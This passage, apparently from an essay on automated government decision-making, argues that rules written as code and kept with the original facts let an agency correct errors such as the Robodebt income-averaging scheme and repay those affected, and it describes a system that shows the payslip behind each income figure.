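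A hybrid could be more useful in a benefits case if the evidence is in payslips and letters. It could list the woman's income for each of the 26 fortnights and show the payslip behind each figure, so that she could spot a misread number. But the agency should first check the fortnightly income she has already reported, and that check needs no neural network. A network that read her payslips would not have made the debt lawful if the developers had kept the averaging rule.

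Language models make it easier to automate rules on a large scale, as the programs for US tax forms showed. If a court finds an automated rule unlawful, the agency can correct it once, rerun the program on past cases and identify everyone who paid too much. Written rules have this advantage over thousands of separate judgements by officials or a neural network, but only if the agency has kept the original facts and is willing to act. The Robodebt inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.
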